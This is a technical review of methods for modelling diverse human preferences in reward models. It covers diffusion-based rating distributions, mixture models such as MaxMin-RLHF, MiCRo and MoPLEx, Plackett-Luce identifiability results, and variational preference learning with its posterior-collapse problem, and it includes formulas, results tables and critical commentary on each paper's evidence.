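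$$\hat\varepsilon=\hat\varepsilon_{\text{blank}}+\omega\,(\hat\varepsilon_{\text{text}}-\hat\varepsilon_{\text{blank}})$$

With ω at 1 the samples follow the learned distribution for the text. The default in this model is 7.

*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) proves that guidance in image models doesn't sample from the distribution people had hoped for, a sharpened version of the learned one in which outputs that fit the prompt become more common. For example, when two classes of data occupy separate ranges, the sharpened distribution for one class is the same at every guidance strength, but strong guidance pushes nearly all samples towards the end of that class's range furthest from the other class.

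Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, derive an exact formula for a case closer to this one, where the learned distribution is an equal mixture of two normal curves with the same standard deviation. The distribution for the blank is a single normal curve with that same standard deviation, centred between them. Guidance multiplies the distance between the two centres by ω but the standard deviations only by √ω. It then shifts weight towards the score the model would produce from a starting number of zero.

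The first effect can turn one peak into two. When two equal groups have centres only 1.6 standard deviations apart, the learned distribution has a single peak. According to the formula, setting ω to 7 produces samples with two clear peaks, and the density midway between them is about a third of the density at the peaks. Guidance can therefore reveal two real groups, but it also makes them look much further apart than they are.

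The reward model doesn't match this setting exactly, since ratings in general vary far more than the blank distribution in the formula, and ten steps follow the process only roughly. Still, Wang and colleagues chose their settings for accurate rankings, and other settings may give more accurate distributions. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, the rating-trained version scored 65.6 with ω at 7 but 57.6 with ω at 1. The score fell to 49.4 with 100 steps instead of ten, though more steps should follow the learned process more closely. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the outputs have several peaks without guidance.

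### Checking the distributions against people

Wang and colleagues, unlike Dorka, compared their model's distributions with human judgements. They used HelpSteer2, in which at least three people rated each response from 0 to 4. They tested only the version trained on ratings, not the one trained on comparisons.

The test ratings don't appear to overlap with the training data. The model learned from the original HelpSteer, whose prompts cover business tasks such as summarising documents. HelpSteer2 has newly collected responses, and more than 95% of its prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users shared. The two datasets use the same rating scale and similar instructions for annotators, so HelpSteer2 is a fair test of whether the model can predict disagreement on new responses, but not on a new kind of rating.

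The first check measured the distance between the predicted distribution and the actual ratings, so lower is better. One baseline predicts the overall distribution of ratings for every response, another predicts the same normal curve for every response, and a third predicts a single value.

| Attribute and model | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
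| Helpfulness: overall distribution | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Helpfulness: normal curve | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 |
| Helpfulness: single value | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness: diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness: overall distribution | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Correctness: normal curve | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
| Correctness: single value | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

The diffusion model did best on all three measures for helpfulness. For correctness it did best only on the Wasserstein distance, while the overall distribution, which doesn't depend on the text, did best on the other two. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability would have to move along the scale, so a model does much better on it if it can predict roughly whether a response is good. The other measures compare the share of people at each rating, so probability that is one rating off counts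 as much as probability that is several off. An L1 distance of 0.907 means that about 45% of the predicted probability is on the wrong rating.

Some of that error is unavoidable because there are so few raters. If the population split evenly between two ratings, a perfect model would still have an average L1 distance of 0.5 from the ratings of three people. But the comparison leaves out the most useful baseline, a single-peaked curve centred on the predicted average for each response. Without it, we can't tell how much of the model's advantage comes from the shape of its distributions and how much from their position.

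In the second check, Wang and colleagues looked for modes directly. They rounded the model's scores to the 0–4 scale and called an output multimodal if the scores fell into separate regions, for example at 1 and 4 with none at 2 or 3. This rule is simpler than the formal tests for modes, and it doesn't account for gaps that arise by chance.

| How people rated the response | Multimodal outputs, helpfulness | Multimodal outputs, correctness |
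|---|---|---|
| Ratings differed by at most 1 point | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Ratings differed by at least 2 points | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Some ratings were low and others high | 63.2% | 62.0% |

The rates rise with human disagreement, even though the model had seen only one person's helpfulness rating per response. It seems that when similar texts get very different ratings, people also tend to disagree about each of them.

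But a multimodal output is a poor guide to whether people disagreed about a particular response. Helpfulness ratings differed by at least 2 points for 43% of all responses. Combined with the rates in the table, this means that about 45% of outputs were multimodal, and that the share of responses with such a difference was only 10 percentage points higher among them, at 53%.

A few of the apparent false alarms may be real conflicts that the raters missed. If people split 70/30 over a response, three raters will all come from the same side 37% of the time. Ratings can also suggest a conflict where none exists. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) leaves out responses with only three ratings because a single dissenting rating could be a wrong click.

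The distributions did improve the model's choices. When Wang and colleagues let the model skip the 30% of choices where its score distributions overlapped most, accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 points across five tests of correctness, and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean score also improved its choices, by less than 0.4 points. Like Siththaranjan and colleagues' cautious rankings, these methods need only a measure of spread or overlap, so they would work just as well if every distribution had one peak.

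### From one response to a group

The diffusion model recovered some information about how ratings of a single response vary. In the rating-trained version, each draw produces all nineteen scores together, so it could in principle represent people who find a response helpful but unsafe. But the helpfulness and safety ratings come from different datasets, and no training example had both. The data therefore contained no direct evidence about whether people who rate a response as helpful also rate it as safe.

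The model draws scores for each response independently, so it can't show whether the upper peaks for the car-ban and assisted-dying responses in the earlier example came from the same people. Reusing the same 32 starting numbers for both responses wouldn't help. When the model produces a single score, higher starting numbers lead to higher scores, so reusing them would always pair the two upper peaks, even if the people who liked one response disliked the other.

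HelpSteer2 could hardly settle the question either. Wang, Dong and colleagues used about 1,000 annotators and report that individual annotators rarely rated the same sets of responses.

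## Mixtures of reward models and the need for longer rankings

A mixture model learns several complete reward functions, called components, each with its own share of the data. Each component scores every response to every prompt, so its scores for the car-ban response and the assisted-dying response come from the same reward function, and nobody has to match separate peaks. A component may not correspond to a set of people, however. That depends on what the training method assigns to the components and how much can be learned from each person's answers.

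### Assigning data to components

Developers often fit a mixture with expectation-maximisation (EM), an algorithm that starts from a guess and alternates between two steps. The first step keeps the components fixed and calculates how likely each one is to have produced each item of data. If component c has share α_c and gives item i the probability P_c(i), its responsibility for the item is

$$\gamma_{i,c}=\frac{\alpha_c\,P_c(i)}{\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,P_l(i)}$$

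The second step refits each component to all the data, with every item weighted by the component's responsibility for it. It also resets each component's share to its average responsibility:

$$\text{minimise } -\sum_i \gamma_{i,c}\log P_c(i),\qquad \alpha_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\gamma_{i,c}$$

The algorithm repeats these steps until the assignments settle. They can settle on a poor solution, so the starting guess matters.

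Suppose two components have equal shares, and an annotator chose A over B. The first component gives that choice a probability of 80% and the second gives it 40%. The first component's responsibility for the choice is (0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or two-thirds, so the choice counts twice as much when the algorithm refits the first component as when it refits the second.

If the data show who made each choice, the algorithm can assign all of one person's choices together by multiplying their probabilities under each component. Suppose a person made ten choices, seven of them twice as likely under the first component and three twice as likely under the second. The combined odds are 2⁷ to 2³, or 16 to 1, so the first component's responsibility for this person is 94%. If the algorithm assigned the choices separately, the first component's responsibility would average only 57%.

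Only the pooled version links a component to particular people. When an algorithm assigns choices one at a time, each component groups choices that follow a similar rule. Those choices could come from people who share preferences, from a single topic, or from anyone choosing in a hurry.

### MaxMin-RLHF assigns people

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) assigns each person to the one component that best explains all of that person's choices. It then trains a language model to maximise the score of whichever group is worst off.

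GPT-4 simulated the annotators in their main test. Each dataset had two groups of 40 simulated users, and the two groups followed different instructions about which responses to prefer. The researchers set the algorithm's number of groups to two and trained it on 30 users from each. After four rounds it had put all 60 in the right group, and it did similarly well on all three datasets. This shows that pooling works when the groups are distinct, their number is known and everyone in a group follows the same instructions, but real people may not form such distinct and uniform groups.

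The benefit for the language model was smaller. On one dataset, GPT-4 preferred the max-min model's answers to the starting model's 57.8% of the time when it judged for one group and 55.6% when it judged for the other. A model trained on a single score, with groups of equal size, got 55.9% and 52.6%. The test used only 50 prompts, so these gaps could easily be due to chance. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, the single-score model's win rate for the smaller group fell to 45%.

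### MiCRo assigns single labels

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, don't use annotators' identities. Their model has several reward functions and a small network that reads the prompt and gives each function a weight. The loss for one comparison is

$$-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(x)\,\sigma\bigl(r_k(x,\text{chosen})-r_k(x,\text{rejected})\bigr)$$

where f_k(x) is the weight of function k for prompt x. Shen and colleagues minimise this loss directly instead of alternating between two steps, but each comparison still affects each function in proportion to its responsibility. The unit of assignment is therefore a single label.

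Shen and colleagues also grouped their training data by rating attribute, not by person. For each attribute in HelpSteer2, such as helpfulness or correctness, they turned the ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the chosen one. They left out pairs on which all the attributes agreed and pooled the rest, which gave 23,500 comparisons. If one response is more helpful and the other more concise, the same annotators' ratings can produce two contradictory comparisons. A component that separates the two represents a criterion that everyone may share.

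The learned weights are also an unreliable measure of group size, because the loss includes a second term that pushes the weights towards being equal. This term prevents one function from getting almost all the weight, but it would also make a 10% minority look larger than it is.

MiCRo has a second stage that adapts the weights to a user. It takes a small number of comparisons with some context attached, such as an instruction from the user, and updates each weight according to how well its function predicts the choice:

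$$f_k \;\leftarrow\; \frac{f_k\,e^{-\mathcal{L}_k/\tau}}{\sum_j f_j\,e^{-\mathcal{L}_j/\tau}}$$

Here 𝓛_k is function k's loss on the comparison and τ controls the size of the update. When τ is 1, this is exactly the assignment step of EM. The network then learns to predict the updated weights from the prompt and the context. Shen and colleagues report that the full system predicts individual preferences about as well as methods trained with full supervision. That is useful for personalisation, but the information about who wants what comes from the added context.

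### What a single model loses on mixed data

Shen and colleagues also prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when the data come from several groups. For one pair of responses, their bound amounts to

$$\text{average loss}\;\ge\;\text{loss if the group were known}+2\rho K\,\mathrm{Var}(p_1,\dots,p_K)$$

where K is the number of groups, ρ is a lower limit on each group's share, and p_k is the chance that someone in group k prefers the first response. The more the groups differ, the larger the variance and the extra loss.

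Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one chooses A 90% of the time while the other chooses it 10% of the time. The bound gives an extra loss of at least 0.32. The best single model predicts 50% and has a loss of 0.69, while a model given each annotator's group would have a loss of 0.33, so the actual extra loss is 0.37.

A mixture with the correct two components would fit these data no better than a single model. It also predicts 50% when the annotator's group is unknown, so its loss is the same 0.69. The extra loss in the theorem measures how much knowing the annotator's group improves the predictions. A mixture of Bradley–Terry models fits anonymous comparisons better than a single model only when no single set of scores can reproduce the vote shares, as with the 70/30 population whose two groups rank three responses in opposite orders.

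### Rankings of more than two responses

One way to get more information from each person is to ask for a ranking. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise choices, all known to come from the same person. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings by treating them as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from all the responses, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on:

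$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_m)=\prod_{t=1}^{m-1}\frac{e^{r(y_t)}}{\sum_{l=t}^{m}e^{r(y_l)}}$$

With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the chance of picking A first is 67% and the chance of then picking B over C is 73%, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 49%.

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two populations that short rankings can't distinguish. In the first, half the people rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In the second, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half rank them B, A, C, D. If each person ranks only two or three of the responses, both populations produce the same data. In both, people disagree about A against B and about C against D, and the populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. Finding that out requires people to rank all four responses. The car-ban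 and assisted-dying example has the same structure.

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that a mixture of k Plackett–Luce components is not identifiable in general when there are at most 2k − 1 responses, even if everyone ranks all of them. Two components therefore require at least four responses, three require six and twelve require 24. The paper also proves that four responses are enough for two components.

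Their proof uses components that give the same score to every response except one, say A. The probability of a ranking then depends only on A's position, so m numbers fully describe a component's predictions for rankings of m responses. If 2k is greater than m, any 2k lists of m numbers are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures that predict the same rankings. Zhao and colleagues choose the components so that each mixture has exactly k of them.

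They apply the result to an earlier study of an Irish election, which fitted four components to voters' rankings of five candidates and interpreted the components as voting blocs. Five candidates are fewer than the eight the result requires, so a quite different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

### How well MoPLEx recovered its groups

Li and colleagues first tested the effect of ranking length on artificial data. Each response was a list of numbers, one per group, and each group ranked the responses by its own number. They trained a small language model with EM on up to 100,000 rankings. With three or four groups, the model assigned pairwise comparisons to groups no better than chance, but it recovered the groups much more accurately from longer rankings.

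Short rankings are hard to assign to the right group even when the components are correct. A choice between two responses has only two outcomes, so for any given pair a model can assign choices to at most two groups, one for each outcome. If there are k equally common groups and the texts don't reveal the group, no method can assign more than 2/k of such choices correctly, which is 67% for three groups and 50% for four. The model did far worse than that, so it had also failed to learn useful components.

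Li and colleagues then used two public datasets. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had rated four responses to each prompt on helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and each criterion was treated as a group. In PERSONA, the groups were twelve synthetic demographic profiles, with preferences given as one pairwise choice at a time. The methods compared included EM-DPO, the mixture method of Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis.

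| Method | Correct group, UltraFeedback | Correct group, PERSONA | Correct order of pairs, UltraFeedback | Correct order of pairs, PERSONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model (DPO) | – | – | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

On UltraFeedback, the older methods barely beat random guessing, which would find the correct criterion 25% of the time. But the test assigned each ranking separately, so MaxMin-RLHF could not use the pooled choices that had worked well in its own experiment.

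The PERSONA result is hard to explain as a discovery about preferences. With twelve equally common profiles and one choice at a time, the ceiling on accuracy is 2/12, or about 17%. The older methods score around that figure, and a small test set could explain the excess. MoPLEx scores far above it, at 57.1%. If the scoring is right, the prompts or responses must differ between profiles in ways that identify them, and a model that uses these differences has learned about the texts rather than about how people choose.

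Longer rankings don't account for most of the UltraFeedback gains either. A version of MoPLEx that broke the rankings into pairs still ordered 71.6% of pairs correctly, well above the other mixture methods. A version with a single Plackett–Luce model got 65.5%, so learning several components clearly helped, but the groups MoPLEx found were criteria applied by one language model.

### Ranking generated responses last

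Neither dataset has rankings long enough to meet the theoretical requirement. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt but would need eight for four components, and PERSONA has two but would need 24. Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings by generating extra responses with the base language model and placing them below all the originals, without asking anyone to rank them.

Li and colleagues checked this assumption with ranking models trained on each UltraFeedback criterion. These models scored over 81% of the generated responses below the originals and placed none in the top two. Up to a fifth of the generated responses may therefore be in the wrong place in the ranking, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

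A more basic problem would remain even if every generated response deserved to be last. The algorithm adds the same kind of text to the bottom of every ranking, no matter who made the ranking. If two populations produce the same rankings of four responses, they still produce the same data after this step, so the longer rankings contain no new information about which preferences go together.

Li and colleagues prove that a mixture becomes identifiable with enough additional responses, if these have different scores within each component. But the proof uses the probabilities of rankings in which generated responses come first or second, and in the augmented data they always come last. To estimate these probabilities, a developer would have to show people the generated responses and let them choose.

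A theorem by Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, leads to a similar conclusion. They study people who rank only their top few responses from a longer list. If everyone ranks their top l, a mixture of k components is not identifiable in general when l + 1 is at most 2k − 1, however long the list is. With four ranked responses and four components, 5 is below the limit of 7. (Li and colleagues' assumption of different scores rules out the particular counterexample in this proof, but it doesn't supply the missing choices.)

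The generated responses did raise the share of correctly ordered pairs, from 70.7% to 75.0% on UltraFeedback and from 59.6% (with 12 responses per ranking) to 76.4% (with 26) on PERSONA. One possible reason is that the generated responses give the model many more examples of poor answers, which would help it judge quality within each component.

### Worst cases and typical cases

"Not identifiable in general" means that at least one mixture cannot be recovered, though most might be. Mathematicians call a model generically identifiable if a randomly chosen mixture has zero probability of being unrecoverable.

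Zhao and colleagues prove that with at least six responses, a mixture of k components is generically identifiable from full rankings if

$$k\le\left\lfloor\frac{m-2}{2}\right\rfloor!$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. This limit grows very quickly with the number of responses m:

| Number of components | Longest ranking known to fail in the worst case | Ranking length proved sufficient in typical cases |
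|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 11 | 8 |
| 12 | 23 | 10 |

A ranking of ten responses is therefore enough to identify nearly all mixtures of twelve components, although some would remain ambiguous even with a ranking of 23. Mixtures of two components are typically identifiable without rankings. In addition to their result for anonymous pairwise comparisons, Zhang and colleagues proved this for choices of a favourite from three responses, when there are at least four responses in total.

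So the 2k − 1 rule doesn't by itself explain why the pairwise methods did so badly in MoPLEx's tests. Poor optimisation or too little information in each choice could also be responsible.

The exceptions also matter more for human preferences than their mathematical rarity suggests. Groups with exactly opposite preferences are an exception for pairwise comparisons. Contested questions often produce groups with nearly opposite preferences, which could take an enormous amount of data to identify. The counterexample in Zhao and colleagues' proof, where people care about one response and are indifferent among the rest, is also plausible.

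Ranking eight or ten long responses is also a lot of work. Zhao and Xia show that two components can always be recovered without such long rankings if people name their top three responses in order, or if some people name their top two while others make pairwise comparisons.

Longer rankings still don't link opinions across prompts. Suppose two groups of equal size anonymously rank ten responses about cars, and later ten about assisted dying. We may be able to recover both groups' preferences on each prompt from the rankings, but swapping the groups on one prompt would leave the predictions unchanged. A mixture model still gives each component scores on both prompts, so it pairs each set of preferences about cars with one about assisted dying. Because the groups are the same size, this pairing comes from how the network generalises from one text to another. That may work well for a criterion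 such as conciseness, which applies to every prompt in the same way, but we have less reason to trust it for political or moral views.

### Shared features

Research on robots has dealt with this by assuming that each reward function is a weighted sum of known features. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The fruit shelf is full, another holds cooked meals, and the third has plenty of room but is for toys. People disagree about which is best, and a robot that averaged their feedback would probably fail.

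Myers and colleagues moved from pairwise comparisons to rankings because a result from Zhao and colleagues implies that pairs are sometimes not enough. Each person ranks a set of robot movements, and the algorithm learns each reward function's weights and its share of the mixture. The same features describe every movement, so information from one ranking carries over to the others. Myers and colleagues extend the condition for typical identifiability to this setting. Ranking six movements at a time is enough for two reward functions, and ranking eight is enough for up to six. To save effort, the algorithm picks the set of movements whose ranking has the highest expected information.

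They deliberately don't group the data by person. A driver who is usually timid may drive aggressively when in a hurry, so one person can supply data for two reward functions. This makes sense for a robot that has to learn several ways of doing a task. It also means that each component describes a way of choosing, and its share is a fraction of the data rather than of the population.

With known features, even three responses at a time can be enough, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis showed earlier for choices of a favourite. Equal groups with opposite views always cancel out in pairwise votes, but not in choices among three responses. Suppose one group gives A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and −2, and an equally large group gives them −2, 0 and 2. Every pairwise vote splits 50/50, but the choices of favourite split 44%, 12% and 44%, rather than the even thirds expected if nobody had a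 preference.

This is consistent with the requirement for longer rankings. Zhao and colleagues let each response have an unrelated score in each component, so only rankings that include a response provide evidence about it. When scores depend on shared features, choices among many sets of three all help determine the same weights. A developer who relies on shared features has to be confident that they include whatever people disagree about.

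### Matching the votes without finding groups

Instead of looking for groups, Halpern and colleagues aim for a collection of reward functions that matches the votes. If function j has weight α_j, and p(A,B) is the share of annotators who prefer A to B, the collection's error is the average over prompts and pairs of

$$\Bigl(\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(A)>r_j(B)]-p(A,B)\Bigr)^2$$

where the bold 1 equals one if function j scores A higher and zero if it doesn't.

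A small collection of reward functions can achieve a low error however many annotators there are. Suppose we draw 25 annotators at random and weight their true reward functions equally. For any pair, the expected squared error is p(1 − p)/25, which is at most 0.01, so the typical error is at most 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to one over the permitted error.

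Finding such a collection is harder, because nobody observes the annotators' reward functions. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect match is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. Their practical method adds reward models one at a time, training each on the remaining error and then giving it a weight. In their experiments, the resulting collections matched the votes better than the best possible single reward function.

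A developer could train a language model on each function and then show users several answers, choose a model at random for each request, or let users pick the model they like. The first two uses need only a reasonable spread of answers. The third works best if each function is close to what some real people want, and matching the votes doesn't guarantee that. In the earlier population, everyone agrees on the ranking A, B, C but presses the wrong button 30% of the time. A collection that gives 70% of its weight to that ranking and 30% to its reverse matches the votes exactly, even though nobody holds the reverse ranking.

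## Using several labels from the same person

Mixture models can pool each person's choices, but they sort people into a fixed number of groups. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead places each user at a point in a continuous space. The method needs no names or demographic details, but the dataset must show which comparisons came from the same person.

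### Inferring a user from a few comparisons

In variational preference learning (VPL), an encoder summarises a few of one user's comparisons as a hidden variable z, a list of numbers. A reward model then scores responses given z, so the same response can get a high score for one user and a low score for another. A few comparisons leave some doubt about what a user wants, so the encoder outputs a normal distribution over z rather than a single value.

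In each training step, the encoder reads a set of comparisons D_h from user h, and the model draws a z from the resulting distribution q(z | D_h). The reward model uses this z to predict a choice by the same user. If the user chose A over B, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_h)}\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(r(A,z)-r(B,z)\bigr)\bigr]-\kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q(z\mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr)$$

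averaged over users. The first term is high when the model gives the user's actual choice a high probability. The second is a penalty with weight κ (the paper writes β). It grows as the user's distribution moves away from p(z), a normal distribution that is the same for everyone. This discourages the encoder from storing every detail of a user's answers.

Two labels per person can distinguish populations whose anonymous votes are identical, and VPL uses labels from the same person across many prompts. For example, if enough annotators judged both the car-ban and the assisted-dying responses, VPL could learn to predict an annotator's opinion on one from their opinion on the other.

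Comparisons still don't show how strongly people feel, so one value of z may produce scores ten times as large as another's. Poddar and colleagues got better results training robots when they replaced each score with the average chance that the user would prefer that outcome to the others in the data. This average is the Borda count for one user, and it puts every user's scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

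### Experiments with simulated users

Poddar and colleagues began with simulated control tasks. In one, different users wanted a robot to go to different places in a maze. An ordinary reward model averaged their goals, and the robot learned to go to the wrong place. In another, five users each ranked five places in a home where a robot could put a bowl. Most ranked the desk first, and the ordinary model learned that preference. VPL reproduced all five users' rewards when given some of their comparisons. The distributional models of Siththaranjan and colleagues predicted a wide spread of rewards for the contested outcomes, but couldn't separate one user's rewards from another's.

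The language experiments also used simulated users. In the Pets dataset, two types of user both like birds most and rabbits least, but disagree about dogs and cats. The other datasets come from UltraFeedback, and each type of user chooses the response with the higher score on one criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows how often models based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted the user's choice.

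| Model | Pets, dogs against cats | Pets, all pairs | UltraFeedback, two criteria | UltraFeedback, four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 63.3% | 94.9% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Distributional | 70.6% | 95.0% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

With Llama 2 7B and two criteria, VPL reached 76.4% and the ordinary model 47.2%.

The datasets make these gaps larger than they would be in ordinary use. For the test with two criteria, Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two users agreed or had no preference. A model that doesn't know the user then can't do better than about 50% accuracy, and every answer from a user helps reveal their type. The answers given to the encoder also came from a fixed set of questions, 100 for GPT-2 and only 16 for Llama. An encoder could do well by learning which answers to those 16 questions belong to which type. Poddar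 and colleagues acknowledge two limitations, the fixed questions and the lack of large, realistic datasets from diverse users.

VPL's gains depended on the users' answers. VPL still beat the other models when the researchers reversed a quarter of the answers given to the encoder, but it lost its advantage when they reversed half, because the answers then contained no information about the user. When all the training data came from one type of user, VPL and the ordinary model were equally accurate, at about 77%.

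### Posterior collapse

VPL's encoder can fail by returning the same distribution for every user. The reward model then predicts choices from the text alone, so each text gets a single score for all users. This failure, called posterior collapse, also occurs in other models with hidden variables.

The penalty in the objective can make ignoring z the best solution. Suppose two equally common types of user disagree on 10% of pairs and always choose consistently. Knowing the type would reduce the loss by 0.69 on each of those pairs, or about 0.07 averaged over all pairs. But if z identifies the type, the KL divergence must average at least 0.69. With κ at 1, the penalty is at least ten times the benefit, so the best model ignores z. Using z can improve the objective only if κ is below 0.1.

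A strong language model makes collapse more likely because its representation of the prompt and response already predicts most choices. The reward model can learn a lot from the text before the encoder learns anything useful about users, and training then does little to make the reward model use z.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report collapse even with κ between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. By the arithmetic above, so small a penalty shouldn't outweigh any real gain in accuracy. On the data with two criteria, VPL also collapsed at the smallest κ but not at ten times that value. The main cause here was therefore probably a failure to learn, which fits Kim and Kim's explanation that preferences in complex text are hard to compress and make the encoder's early output unreliable. Once the reward model ignores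 z, the penalty is the only influence left on the encoder, and even a tiny one can gradually pull every user's distribution to p(z). (For UltraFeedback, Poddar and colleagues had set κ to zero.)

### Reversing a user's choices

To test whether the encoder's output depends on a user's choices, Kim and Kim swapped the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons and gave the encoder both the original and swapped versions. If it returns the same distribution for both, z contains no information about which responses the user preferred.

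On Pets, VPL failed this test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but passed with a 3-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, reversing the choices changed the sign of the mean of z and left its variance about the same. So two groups with exactly opposite preferences ended up on opposite sides of the space, although their votes would cancel out if they were anonymous and the groups were equally large.

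Kim and Kim's method, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), trains the encoder to behave this way. If μ is the mean for the real user and μ′ the mean for the reversed one, the main part of the extra loss is

$$\tfrac12\bigl(1+\cos(\mu,\mu')\bigr)$$

which is 1 when the two means point in the same direction and 0 when they point in opposite directions. A smaller term keeps the variances alike. SPL also passes z through a series of transformations, called a flow, that can turn the normal distribution into more complicated shapes. The flow separates what changes when the choices are reversed from what stays the same. Finally, z rescales and shifts the representation of the text, which gives it more direct control over the score.

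The table shows results with κ at 0.000003. A dimension of z counts as active if its mean varies noticeably between users.

| Data and model size | Accuracy, Bradley–Terry | Accuracy, VPL | Accuracy, SPL | Active dimensions, VPL | Active dimensions, SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% | – | – |
| Pets, 8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% | – | – |
| Two criteria, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 88% | 93% |
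| Two criteria, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 91% | 97% |
| Four criteria, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 0% | 82% |
| Four criteria, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 0% | 96% |

On the data with four criteria, VPL collapsed at every κ that Kim and Kim tried, while SPL never collapsed and had an advantage of about 5 points. With two criteria, about 90% of the dimensions of VPL's hidden variable were active, yet VPL was no more accurate than a model given no information about the user. A hidden variable can therefore differ from user to user without containing useful information about their preferences.

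The flow seems to have mattered more than the extra loss. On the four-criterion data with the 8B model, VPL with only the extra loss added still collapsed, with an accuracy of 57.2%. Removing the extra loss from the full method lowered accuracy only from 62.2% to 62.1%, though the drop was larger with the 3B model, from 61.6% to 58.5%.

*VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from a few survey answers, uses the same mirroring rule. It also refines each person's z with 100 optimisation steps on that person's answers, because a shared encoder may summarise some people poorly.

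### Discrete hidden variables

A hidden variable with only a few possible values would correspond more directly to groups. *Latent Preference Coding* (2025) uses one, with a fixed list of codes that each represent a factor behind preferences. But the model infers the mix of codes from a prompt or a single comparison, so the codes don't show which preferences belong to the same person.

*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses several labels from each user. It adapts VPL to federated learning, in which each user's data stay on a separate device, called a client. The method uses Gumbel-softmax, a technique for making nearly discrete choices while keeping a model trainable, to set how much the other clients influence each client's p(z), while z remains continuous.

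Their plots show two distinct groups of clients, partly because of how the experiment was set up. The researchers gave half of the clients only helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF and the other half only harmlessness comparisons. They also set the number of groups to two. During training, the server repeatedly splits the clients into equal groups and pulls each client's z towards its group's reference point. This procedure would tend to produce two clusters even if preferences varied smoothly.

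The clusters match the two types of data, which the procedure doesn't guarantee. But helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF mostly come from different kinds of conversation, so the encoder may have separated the clients by topic instead of by preference.

With ten clients and the Gemma-2B model, GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers more helpful than the starting model's in 73.2% of comparisons and more harmless in 96.3%. A plain federated version of VPL got 66.8% and 89.2%. These win rates are weak evidence of whether the clients were grouped correctly. With a smaller model, they barely changed when 80% of the clients had helpfulness data, even though dividing the clients equally should then have put some of them in the wrong group.

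### Preference directions without identities

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) try to train without annotator identities. They build on *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025), which treats preferences as directions in a language model's representation of text. Kalra and colleagues apply the idea to recordings of simulated robots and vehicles.

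Kalra and colleagues turn each recording into a list of numbers and subtract the rejected recording's list from the preferred one's. They then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which these differences vary most, and they interpret those directions as a shared basis for people's preferences.

The choices have very little influence on these directions, however. Let d_i be the first recording's numbers minus the second's in comparison i, and let s_i be +1 if the person chose the first and −1 if they chose the second. The difference between the preferred and rejected recordings is s_i d_i. PCA uses the covariance matrix of these differences:

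$$C=\frac1n\sum_i (s_i d_i)(s_i d_i)^\top-mm^\top=\frac1n\sum_i d_i d_i^\top-mm^\top,\qquad m=\frac1n\sum_i s_i d_i$$

Reversing a choice changes the sign of s_i, but s_i² is always 1, so the first term does not depend on the choices. The choices affect the directions only through the mean difference, m.

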